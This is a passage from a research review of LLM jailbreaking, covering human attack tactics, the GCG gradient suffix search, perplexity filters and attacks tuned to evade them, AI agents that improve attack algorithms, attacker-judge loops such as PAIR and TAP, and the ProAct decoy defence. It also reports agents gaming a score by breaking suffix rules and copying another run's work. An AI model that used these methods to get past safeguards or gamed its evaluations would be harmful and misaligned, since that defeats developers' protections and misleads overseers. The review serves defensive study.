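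measured δ = (p − q) × true δ

If p is a quarter, as in the sample that Lin and colleagues labelled, and q is near zero, a large true difference of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.15. Nobody has measured p or q for the two million conversations, and the true difference may still be small. Creo and colleagues have shown that toxic conversations are about as complex as other conversations, but people trying to beat a safeguard may be a minority of those who have toxic conversations.

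### Simple text can be a strong attack

Better labels wouldn't settle the question, because an attack that is simple to read can still work. Shen and colleagues found no significant relationship between a jailbreak prompt's length and its success rate.

A dispute in June 2026 gives a more recent example. The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable 5, temporarily taking it offline, after Amazon researchers reported a way round its safeguards. According to Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, the model refused to review code for security issues but fixed the code when the researchers just asked it to. An attacker could use the repairs to locate the flaws. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, had read the researchers' report. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she denies that this was a bypass, because defenders need to make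 exactly this request. Anthropic called it a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" in a statement that Willison quotes. Whether or not it was a jailbreak, measures of length, vocabulary and toxicity would not have singled out the request.

Experts, by contrast, do build elaborate attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen of the jailbreaks hide the request and the answer in a cipher. Such text would probably look unusual on several of the complexity measures, but a toxicity classifier would probably classify it as ordinary chat. The scoring rule would therefore tend to miss the attacks that exceed the supposed human ceiling. All 28 also use fixed templates, so once an expert has written one, using it takes little ingenuity. That weakens the claim of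 a human ceiling and makes copying a greater concern.

Even without ciphers, the average is a poor measure of the best attackers. In the data Shen and colleagues collected, 632 of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Those 28 would hardly affect an average over thousands of conversations, though their prompts may reach many other users.

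### Old logs and easy targets

The WildChat data that Zhao and colleagues describe run from April 2023 to May 2024, and about three-quarters of the conversations used GPT-3.5. Attackers seldom needed elaborate jailbreaks then. Even without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the forbidden questions that Shen and colleagues asked it. The jailbreaks in such logs may have stayed at the same level of complexity over time only because people had no reason to try harder.

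Zhao and colleagues attribute the June 2023 drop in toxic answers to an update that OpenAI made that month. WildChat's users did not respond by writing more complex messages, which supports the idea of a ceiling, at least for casual users. But the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected were longest in June, September and November 2023, which were also months when OpenAI released models with stronger safeguards, so the people who wrote jailbreaks for others seem to have adapted. Toxic answers also fell mainly in one step, which makes the drop weak evidence that defences keep improving relative to attacks.

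Newer evidence of progress comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said that the institute's team had broken one model in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break another model released six months later. Davies attributes such gains mainly to developers' investment in safeguards. The team has still broken every model it has tried, and it has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defences improved.

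Repeating the original study on newer logs would be difficult. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, according to *Worth the Wait* (2026). However, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that the public version leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations, which a scoring rule based on toxicity would need. Traffic also has huge, irregular spikes late in the data, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024.

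### What people try

Researchers who study tactics directly find a lot of variety. The early catalogues are dated because they describe attacks on much weaker safeguards. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) sorted prompts from one website into ten patterns. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), researchers asked skilled jailbreakers about their methods and reasons, and identified 35 techniques, according to PsyPost. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) drew on LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, the two logs that dominate the complexity study. The resulting collection has more than 13,000 tactics, according to *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026). Role-play was a common theme, but the most frequent groups of tactics made up only a small fraction of the collection. People can evidently try many different tactics without changing the complexity of their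 text.

Individual attackers are less varied. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 41 participants in the "Expert" groups, or 95.3%, imitated existing jailbreak prompts to some degree, often down to the keywords. A newer experiment found a strong preference for stories and personas. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack a small Italian language model. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers labelled each conversation by tactic, and many had more than one label:

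| Tactic | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and fictional scenarios | 696 | 15.1% |
| Giving the model conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Feeding in false or gradually worsening context | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding or disguising the text | 139 | 9.4% |
| No tactic, just asking | 110 | 6.4% |

Role-play was the students' favourite technique, appearing in 51% of the conversations. Feeding in bad context worked slightly more often, but the numbers are so small that the difference could easily be chance. Role-play was therefore a reasonable choice, and its popularity is useful to defenders because they can predict that attackers will try it.

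The same caution applies to the best-known jailbreak, the "Do Anything Now" persona. In WildChat, 531 users tried it, more than tried any of the other six prominent prompts that Zhao and colleagues tracked. Its measured success rate was only 15.8%, against 38% to 71% for the others, but they counted a success only when the answer scored as toxic. That lowers the rate for a general-purpose prompt that people also use for requests without offensive content. The persona worked in 7 of the 22 student conversations that used it, more than twice the overall rate.

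Persuasion and gradual steering don't require strange text. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which classic principles of persuasion raised models' compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3%. Securing a small commitment first worked best. In other studies it cites, attacks that began with innocuous requests and escalated over several turns succeeded 84% to 94% of the time. Skilled people are good at this but slow. *M2S* (2025) describes a set of 537 successful multi-turn jailbreaks that took dozens of professional sessions to produce. Scoring each message separately for toxicity is likely to miss the early steps of these attacks, which are harmless on their own.

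### Habits a defender can exploit

A toxicity filter is built to recognise offensive language, so it also stops attackers who ask crudely, but a careful attacker can leave that language out. Training a filter on real chats helps, but it can also make the filter depend on those users' habits. A model that Lin and colleagues trained on half of their messages caught 83.5% of the jailbreaks in the other half. Most of those messages came from the same two weeks of the same service, so the result doesn't show how well the filter would work against people with different habits.

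Detectors that look for familiar tactics rely on attackers repeating them. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to spot jailbreak attempts in 91 of the conversations that had succeeded. It recognised 65.9% of them unaided and 78.0% when given the researchers' catalogue of human tactics. GPT-5 missed about a fifth of the attacks both times, even though students had written them all and the researchers had refined the catalogue on the same conversations.

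Attackers' reuse of whole prompts is the easiest habit for defenders to exploit, but the resulting defence can be brittle. In November 2023, the success rate of the main jailbreak families that Shen and colleagues tested against GPT-3.5 fell from 67% to 10%. The new version refused even simple arithmetic when it came with one of the known prompts, which suggests that OpenAI had taught the model, or a filter around it, to recognise those prompts. When Shen and colleagues put random typos into 10% of the words, the success rate of the most effective prompt rose from 48% to 86%. Fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to beat the original rate. This is close to what Han and Zhu call fragile safety.

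Copying jailbreaks also depends on having public places to find them. Reddit banned its main ChatGPT jailbreak community in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025), which makes jailbreaks harder for casual users to find but also deprives AI developers of a convenient place to monitor them. According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, people now discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. Shen and colleagues had already found Discord users asking one another to keep prompts off public sites to avoid detection.

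Most people also stop early. The students' conversations averaged about three attacking messages. Many users have little at stake. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) describes a survey in which people said they jailbreak chatbots to explore boundaries, for entertainment, or to get information the chatbot withholds. Such users would spend far less time than the seven hours of expert work, so safeguards that slow an attack down are more effective against them, whether or not their designers planned it that way.

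## Gradient search, and AI agents that improve it

People who write jailbreaks by hand often rely on role-play and tend to give up after a few messages. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that does neither. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short string of text that it builds by trial and error until the model complies. Many later attacks are variations on GCG, and its design makes it fairly easy to see which human errors this kind of search removes and which new errors it introduces.

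### How the search works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities along a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. GCG looks for the suffix that minimises

L(x) = −log p(chosen reply | x)

where x is the full input, including the suffix. This quantity, called the loss, is zero if the model is certain to give the chosen reply, and it grows as the reply becomes less likely.

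The chosen reply is an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request. Zou and colleagues found that a model that began this way tended to go on and answer the request. A complete set of dangerous instructions would be too specific a target, because a question has many possible answers and a suffix built to produce one particular text would be useless for other requests. A first word of agreement alone would be too loose, because a suffix that got the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also score well.

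Searching over text is hard because a token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another token. Someone with the model's weights can compute a gradient, which estimates how much each possible swap would lower the loss. The estimate is rough because gradients describe tiny changes and a swap is a large one, so GCG uses it only to shortlist swaps. For a 20-token suffix, it lists the 256 most promising replacements at each position, or 5,120 swaps. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each and keeps the suffix with the lowest actual loss. After 500 steps, it has tested 256,000 candidates.

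Zou and colleagues acknowledge that all the parts of GCG already existed in similar forms, and they attribute its performance to the combination. AutoPrompt, the closest earlier method, picks one position in advance at each step, whereas GCG compares swaps at all of them. This difference had a large effect. With the same number of tests per step, GCG forced Vicuna, an open model, to produce 88% of a set of exact harmful strings, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2, the figures were 57% and 3%.

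To make a universal suffix, the program adds up the losses over 25 requests, bringing in a new request each time the suffix works on all the earlier ones. The suffixes worked on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84 of 100 to Llama-2.

### Fewer human habits, but not a best response

GCG chooses suffix tokens that lower the loss, whether or not the result is readable or tells a good story, so it can add a stray bracket as easily as a polite phrase. It also keeps searching after repeated refusals that might make a person lose interest. Because it uses the model's own weights, it almost completely meets one of the four requirements for a best response, but it falls short on the other three.

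GCG searches more suffixes than a person could, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^90 possible ones. Because it changes one token at a time, it can get stuck at a local optimum, a suffix that no single swap improves although a very different suffix would do better. The results on Llama-2 suggest that this happens often. When Zou and colleagues built a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, 56% of the requests succeeded, whereas one universal suffix succeeded on 84% of new requests. Each separate search could in principle have found that universal suffix or a better one, though the universal search used more computing power because it tested candidates on many requests at once.

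GCG also considers a narrow range of actions, because it never changes the request. One of the paper's authors took the requests that had failed against GPT-3.5 and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one, with the suffix still attached. Nearly all of them then worked. Asking for a tutorial instead of instructions was often enough, a change that a person thinks of easily but GCG cannot make.

Gradient search also optimizes only a proxy for what an attacker wants. A low loss means the model is likely to start by agreeing, but it doesn't measure whether the rest of the response is accurate or useful. More search can even make the attack worse. When Zou and colleagues tested suffixes on closed models that weren't used in the search, the success rate rose during the first half of a run and then fell, although the loss on the models used in the search was still slowly decreasing.

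GCG requires white-box access, so attackers can't run it directly on a model whose developer keeps the weights secret. They can, however, transfer suffixes found on open models. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) showed that some newer searches need no gradients, though they set off a very large number of misuse flags.

GCG's optimised suffixes are also fragile, and random character changes tend to break them. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) describes a defence called SmoothLLM that exploits this by making six copies of each query and randomly changing 10% of the characters in each. By contrast, typos strengthened the well-known human prompt that Shen and colleagues tested.

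### Filters for improbable text

The most obvious sign of GCG is that its suffixes look like gibberish. Defenders can measure this with perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a text of n tokens,

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. It is a behavioural defence by the test set out earlier, but it relies on the typical behaviour of a machine rather than a human attacker. Prompts that people write as ordinary prose, such as most role-play, would usually pass.

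In August 2023, a month after GCG appeared, *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) reported that GCG's suffixes had extremely high perplexity. A perplexity threshold alone also flagged too many ordinary prompts, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and prompt length, which solved that problem and still caught most of the attacks.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried to break a filter of this kind. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in a standard test set, so that the filter would react only to the suffixes. Across five models, at most 1% of GCG's prompts got through. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and changed the search's objective to

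(1 − α) × (loss on the chosen reply) + α × (improbability of the suffix)

A larger α puts more weight on making the suffix look normal. At α = 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed a stricter version that scores the text in chunks of ten tokens. At higher values of α, GCG did no better than asking directly. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the chunked filter from 17% to 32%.

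This surprised Jain and colleagues, because attacks on image classifiers can usually satisfy an added constraint easily. They blamed the available search methods for text, which were weak and needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than those for images. They left open whether better methods would be found. The filter also flagged almost one in ten ordinary prompts. They considered it too crude to use alone but potentially useful for sending suspicious prompts to other defences or for spotting malicious users.

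Better searches arrived within weeks. *AutoDAN* (2023) describes a gradient attack that builds readable suffixes. In a test with a perplexity filter in front of GPT-3.5, all of its prompts passed the filter and none of GCG's did. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) uses a deliberately simple setting where the only forbidden output is the word "purple". A perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary attack suffixes from natural prompts until the researchers adapted the attack to produce prompts that scored as far more probable than natural ones. A defender could also block suspiciously predictable text, but an attacker who knew this could presumably aim for the normal range.

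Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, made a broader comparison of attacks, using a filter that scores text by how often its short word sequences occur in ordinary writing. When they adapted the attacks to this filter, GCG's success rate fell only from 28% to 24%, and that of an attack based on random search fell from 89% to 82%. They argue that earlier tests had given defenders a false sense of security. The effective adapted attacks still used rare word pairs, a pattern that can be detected. Even without a filter, GCG was much less successful against these newer models than it had been against Vicuna.

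Attackers can also lower a prompt's perplexity by surrounding an odd suffix with enough ordinary text, because perplexity is an average. *GhostPrompt* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, reports that a filter flagged almost all of the attack prompts, but that this kind of padding restored some of the attack's success. It also reports that the filter blocked an unacceptable number of harmless prompts. Scoring short chunks of text counters the padding. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* goes further and scores each token along with its neighbours.

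The search therefore produced gibberish because of how people had set it up, and they could change the setup. A filter that checks the model's output is harder to get round, because the answer has to contain the harmful content to be useful to the attacker, however the question is worded. The natural-looking suffixes in *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) passed perplexity filters that stopped GCG, but they lost this advantage when the researchers used a classifier that judged the meaning of the answer.

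### Agents that rewrite the search

Two years after GCG, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) called gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and described automated attacks in general as slow, expensive and routinely worse than skilled people. In March 2026, *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents could improve the search methods themselves. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, 33 attack methods published from 2019 to 2026, including GCG, along with their results. The agent's job was to write a better search algorithm rather than to write jailbreaks.

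The agent worked in a loop, in which it read the existing code and scores, proposed and programmed a new variant, ran it on a graphics processor and used the result to plan the next attempt. The researchers could step in if it got stuck or started cheating. All methods had the same suffix length and amount of computation, so a new one couldn't score higher just by running longer. The researchers calculated the final scores on targets the agent had never seen.

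They ran this loop on two kinds of problem. In one, the agent attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reads a message and decides whether it violates a safety policy. An attack succeeded if the model classified a harmful message as safe. In the first results, from March 2026, the best new algorithm succeeded on 40% of held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the earlier methods succeeded on at most 10%. Getting past this classifier doesn't produce harmful text, so an attacker would also need a jailbreak for the model it protects.

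In the other problem, which was unrelated to safety, the agent had to find a 15-token input that made a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. A random string has no meaning to exploit, so the task measures how good the search is. The researchers then ran the resulting algorithms against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads for someone else. The best algorithms made it output a fixed, harmless word in all 50 test cases. The best prior method, with automatically tuned settings, succeeded 82% of the time.

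The algorithms behind that 100% did generalise, since the agents had never worked on Meta-SecAlign, but the researchers ran each search afresh with full access to the model's gradients. They also worked directly with token IDs, so some of the suffixes, once written out as text, may split into different tokens when a model reads them, and may then fail. An outsider typing into a chat window has neither the gradients nor control over the tokens. But in a different test, Nasr and colleagues had already broken the same family of models 96% of the time with a search that operates on ordinary text.

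The suffixes also differed between the two models. Those that fooled the safety classifier were mostly unreadable, and a perplexity filter might well catch them, since nothing in the search penalised improbable text. Many of those that worked on Meta-SecAlign contained fragments resembling injections written by people, so a search with no preference for human language can evidently find human tactics when those work. Panfilov and colleagues note that Boreiko and colleagues had seen such fragments with other models trained to resist attacks.

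### Where the improvement came from

Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithms from the agents, which mostly combined ideas from two or more published methods and then adjusted the settings. Most versions differed from an earlier one only in those settings, and the few new ideas mainly helped searches that had got stuck.

This was enough because the earlier methods had left a lot of room for improvement. Automatic tuning of GCG's settings alone lowered its loss on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, from 7.62 to 5.32. Testing how well dozens of existing methods combine is tedious, and an agent can do it around the clock. The agents therefore removed some human errors from the search, but these were made by researchers who design attacks and are different from the habits of people who type jailbreaks into a chatbot.

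The agents relied heavily on human work. In one experiment, the agent had only GCG to build on, and its best loss on the random-string task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole collection. These losses are averages per token, so a loss of 0.12 means that the model gives each target token a probability of about 89%, and a loss of 2.12 means about 12%. For a ten-token string, the model would produce the whole string almost a third of the time at the lower loss and practically never at the higher one.

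Starting from one old method, the agent reached a loss of 2.12, which is also worse than the 1.70 that the researchers got by using a simple program to tune the best published method. The agent had web access during this experiment and could have looked up other methods, so the result may overstate what it can do without that access. In a parallel GCG-only run, a different agent found a Claude run on the same computers and tried to copy its solutions, so the researchers had to stop it and go back to an earlier point.

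Some older automated attacks also get part of their strength from human ingenuity. One well-known random-search attack normally starts from an elaborate prompt that people wrote. When Panfilov and colleagues removed this prompt and other jailbreak-specific parts for the random-string task, the attack's average loss was 12.3, far worse than GCG's 4.4. They caution that a method can rank low on this task and still be effective at jailbreaking.

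The agents also had trouble with the objective, which in GCG rewards agreement as a substitute for harm. During a run against the safety classifier, Claude stopped finding legitimate improvements after about 95 versions, with the loss at about 1.19. It then began to game the score by using longer suffixes than the rules allowed, searching for lucky random starting points, and beginning each run from the previous run's best suffix. These changes cut the loss on the training example to 0.03 but didn't help on held-out requests.

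### Two agents with the same idea

The researchers repeated the random-string task with agents built on other companies' models. These are the losses on Qwen-2.5-7B, where lower is better:

| Method | Loss on the strings used for development | Loss on held-out strings |
|---|---|---|
| Best from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Best from Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Best from GPT-5.5, without its shortcut | 1.06 | 2.10 |
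| Best published method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best from GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| The same published method, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Claude and Kimi arrived at the same algorithm. Both agents combined the same two published ideas and changed the same three settings, though to different values. If attackers who start separately arrive at the same method and do equally well, it may be the best available, and a defender could plan for it as for any best response.

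Several results count against that reading. In the random-string task, the input is longer than the target, so it could simply include the target. GPT-5.5 noticed this within eight attempts and reached a held-out loss of 0.04. Panfilov and colleagues told it to stop because they wanted better search methods, and the shortcut did poorly against Meta-SecAlign. But it shows that 0.24 was far from the best possible score, and that Claude and Kimi both missed a solution many people would think of.

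The shared algorithm wasn't the best on every model either. On Llama-2-7B, which Claude had used during development, Claude's version with the lowest loss on Qwen had a loss of 4.49, compared with 3.05 for tuned GCG and 4.15 for GCG with its original settings. On a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, an older published method beat every Claude version that the researchers tested. Claude's best algorithms still had the lowest average loss over the five models, at 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method.

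The two agents also weren't really independent. They had the same collection of methods, similar instructions and the same model to attack. Claude ended up with different algorithms in two separate runs against the safety classifier, so even the same agent doesn't always converge. Most likely, Claude and Kimi both chose well from the same short list. In quantal response terms, they resemble attackers with a high λ who consider only some of their options. They are much less likely to pick a bad option from the list, but neither considers methods missing from it.

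Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the lack of new ideas may come from how they set up the loop, which treats each complete attack as one experiment and leaves little room to explore half-formed ideas. They regard their results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. The Kimi run used only a $20 subscription and five data-centre graphics processors.

They recommend that developers treat attacks of this kind as the minimum that any new defence should survive. A developer has the white-box access that most attackers lack, and can run the search before release. If agents with the same library tend to produce similar attacks, the search should reveal many of the attacks that others would find with the same tools. But a developer who then tuned the defence to those attacks would be relying on a new set of attack patterns, which could change as soon as someone added another method to the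 library.

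## Language models as attackers, and defences that fool their judges

A language model can search for jailbreaks without gradients by writing messages, reading the replies and trying again, as a human attacker would. It needs only the access any customer has, so it can attack models whose developers keep the weights secret, and it writes ordinary prose, which perplexity filters usually let through. But it depends on a judge to decide whether an attempt has worked, and several research groups have built defences designed to fool the judge.

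### Attacker, target and judge

Two attacks from 2023, PAIR and TAP, set the pattern for later attacks. Each instructs an attacker model to get a target model to comply with a harmful request. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker then uses the answer and score to revise the prompt, and the cycle repeats until the judge scores an answer as a success or the attempts run out. TAP adds branching and pruning. It writes several variants of each prompt, drops those that have strayed from the request, and continues only from the ones that score best.

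In PAIR, the target sees each prompt without the earlier ones. Later systems spread the attack over a conversation, as skilled human attackers do. In X-Teaming (2025), several language models plan a conversation that leads gradually to the harmful request, and they adjust the plan as the target replies. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) gives results for both on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Against Claude Sonnet 3.5, PAIR succeeded on 3% of the requests and X-Teaming on 68%. Against GPT-5.2, the rates were 39% and 76%.

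Refusals give these attackers feedback. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, ran PAIR against a model with an input filter. The attack had succeeded in 12% of cases after one step, 36% after three and 100% after five, and they conclude that accurate refusals guide the attacker towards a prompt that works. The evidence for this is weak. The figures appear to cover only attacks that eventually succeeded, so they would have to reach 100%, and repeated attempts would raise the total even without feedback. A better test would compare PAIR with an attacker that never sees the refusals.

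### What makes a model good at attacking

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They first retrained the attacker models on about 1,500 harmful examples so that none would refuse to take part. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its general ability, as measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

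For each target, they fitted a curve of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (capability gap)

where p is the share of requests on which the attack succeeded at least once in up to 25 attempts. The capability gap is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the target's, after the same logarithmic transformation. The curve is S-shaped. An attacker that matches or exceeds its target usually does well, and its success falls quickly once the target pulls ahead.

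Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to predict that human attackers will become less and less effective against new models. They treat a human attacker as a model that scores 0.898 on MMLU-Pro and never improves. But a deployed model becomes easier to break each time someone releases a more capable open model that can attack it.

The forecast for people is shaky because an exam score is a poor measure of how well someone manipulates a chatbot. Even among models, attack success correlated more closely with scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with scores in science and engineering. Safety training also matters, and four early Llama models were much harder to break than their ability predicted. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attackers with only a billion parameters that were trained to break other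 models and succeeded against much larger ones. General ability helps a model working from instructions, but specialised training can partly replace it.

A language model may need very little instruction to jailbreak another. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models one set of written instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. They used 70 harmful requests and three language models as judges. The reported success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairings produced an answer with the highest harm score. Claude 4 Sonnet gave such an answer to only 2 of the 70 requests, whichever model attacked it, while DeepSeek-V3 did so for 63. When the researchers put the requests to DeepSeek-V3 directly, it gave such an answer to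 3.

The attackers also made mistakes. Qwen3 reached the top score on only 13% of requests, largely because it kept explaining its strategy to the target. Sometimes it dropped its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to stop after one harmful answer, and Gemini often thanked the target. Hagendorff and colleagues call this early stopping satisficing, or settling for a good enough result. It differs from the behaviour of people who quit after a few refusals. Grok 3 Mini, instead of stopping, kept asking for more detail.

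### Borrowed tactics

The reasoning models used tactics also found in logs of human jailbreakers: flattery or friendly conversation in 85% of cases, educational or research framing in 69% and hypothetical situations in 66%. However, Hagendorff and colleagues had listed most of these tactics in the models' instructions, and saw little creativity beyond the list. The models may have been following instructions more than drawing on what they had learned from human writing.

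In *AgenticRed*, Yuan and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom by having GPT-5 design whole attack systems, including how to generate, test and combine prompts. In each generation, GPT-5 programmed several candidates, and the researchers kept the one that broke the target most often. The best system succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests to Llama-2-7B, while the best published method in their comparison succeeded on 60%. Without retuning, evolved systems also succeeded on every request to GPT-5.1 and 88% of those to GPT-5.2.

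GPT-5 kept reusing published ideas. It used attack templates and a genetic method of mixing prompts in all ten generations, and a known technique for suppressing refusals in eight. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5's training on existing jailbreak research. GPT-5 also depended on a good human design to start from. When the researchers removed the stronger of its two starting systems, the results stopped improving after the second generation. The agents that rewrote gradient searches similarly relied on earlier human work.

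Some evidence suggests that language models do not attack exactly as people do. The specially trained attackers in the survey found tactics such as repetition and placing summaries before a request, which are readable but not typical of human persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues also observe that automated attacks do not naturally produce some tricks that people discovered, such as splitting a request into pieces, although these tricks work on many models once found. Models working from written instructions therefore seem to use only some of the tactics that people use. Rewarding a model for success can lead it to tactics outside the human range, as happened in later reinforcement-learning attacks.

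A detector trained on human tactics should remain somewhat useful against models instructed to use those tactics. However, it would face many more attempts than a person would make, and a system that combines familiar tactics can be more effective than one that uses any single tactic.

### When the judge is wrong

If the judge in this loop scores a harmless answer as harmful (a false success), the search may end too soon. If it scores a harmful answer as a failure (a missed success), the attacker abandons a prompt that works.

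Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured how often judges label failed jailbreaks as successes and how often they miss real successes. Of the responses that a specialised classifier labelled as successes, 83.5% were correctly labelled, and the classifier detected 97.4% of the real successes. For three general-purpose language models, 81% to 94% of the success labels were correct, but the models detected only 6% to 65% of the real successes. Adding a sentence of refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer changed those models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases.

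False successes become more likely the longer a search runs. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a fraction f of failed attempts, independently each time. The chance of at least one false success in n failed attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 5%, this comes to 72% after 25 attempts. A real judge's errors probably aren't independent, since similar answers tend to fool it in similar ways. But the attacker looks for answers that score well, which makes the problem worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that repeated sampling can accumulate false positives. It also cites work showing that models sometimes produce answers that sound harmful but are not, even without a defence designed to elicit them.

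Judging errors also affect published results. Yuan and colleagues had five people check 200 answers from their experiments. The automated judge mostly agreed with them, but it accepted a quarter of the answers they considered failures. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026), an attack appeared to succeed 12 times out of 50, but most of the 12 answers were code outlines with no harmful content.

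Experienced attackers already consider false successes when choosing a judge. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes a team's entry in an Amazon contest in which automated attackers tried to get coding assistants to produce malicious code. One judge the team tested caught 98.8% of malicious code, but only 62.5% of the successes it reported were real. The team chose a judge that caught only 75.0% but whose reported successes were real 88.2% of the time, because false successes would have led the team's planning program to concentrate on the wrong attacks.

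### A harmless answer that looks like success

ProAct, a defence that Zhao and colleagues released in October 2025 and revised in February 2026, deliberately tries to mislead the attacker's judge. It answers a detected attack with harmless text that looks like a successful jailbreak. If the judge labels that text a success, the search stops before it finds a real jailbreak.

The formal idea is short. Let J(r) be 1 if the attacker's judge accepts answer r as harmful, and 0 otherwise. Let H(r) be 1 if the answer really is harmful. The attacker wants harm but can't see H, so it looks for prompts that make J as high as possible on average. ProAct tries to make the average of

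J(r) × (1 − H(r))

as high as possible. This product is 1 only when the judge accepts an answer that is harmless. In terms of the four requirements for a best response, ProAct attacks the objective. It lets the attacker search well for the wrong thing.

ProAct first uses a language model to check whether the target has refused the request. If it has, a defender model writes a fake answer. The defender receives only a short summary of the topic, not the original prompt, which lowers the risk that it will produce something harmful itself. ProAct then tests the fake on its own stand-in for the attacker's judge. If the stand-in rejects the fake, it gives its reasons and the defender tries again. Many of the fakes consist of a confident introduction followed by meaningless text in a code such as Base64 or Morse, presented as the instructions.

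The researchers tested ProAct with four attackers, six target models and four sets of harmful requests. Besides PAIR, TAP and X-Teaming, they used DAGR, an attack that looks for a diverse range of prompts. These are some of the results on HarmBench, as the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded without and with ProAct:

| Attacker | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
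| PAIR | 57 → 3 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| TAP | 59 → 2 | 3 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| DAGR | 92 → 26 | 68 → 6 | 32 → 3 |
| X-Teaming | 100 → 52 | 86 → 33 | 54 → 29 |

ProAct cut the success rates of PAIR and TAP to nearly zero, though both attacks were already weak against the better-defended models. X-Teaming still succeeded on about half of the requests to Qwen-7B, probably because ProAct acts only after a refusal, and a conversation that escalates gradually may never trigger one. The drop in X-Teaming's success rate ranged from 91 points (100% to 9%) to 10 points (79% to 69%), depending on the model and request set.

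When ProAct was combined with an output filter that could also trigger its fake answers, X-Teaming's success rate on GPT-4.1-mini fell to between 0% and 2%, compared with 8% to 26% with the filter alone. DAGR still succeeded on 30% to 41% of requests, about the same as with ProAct alone.

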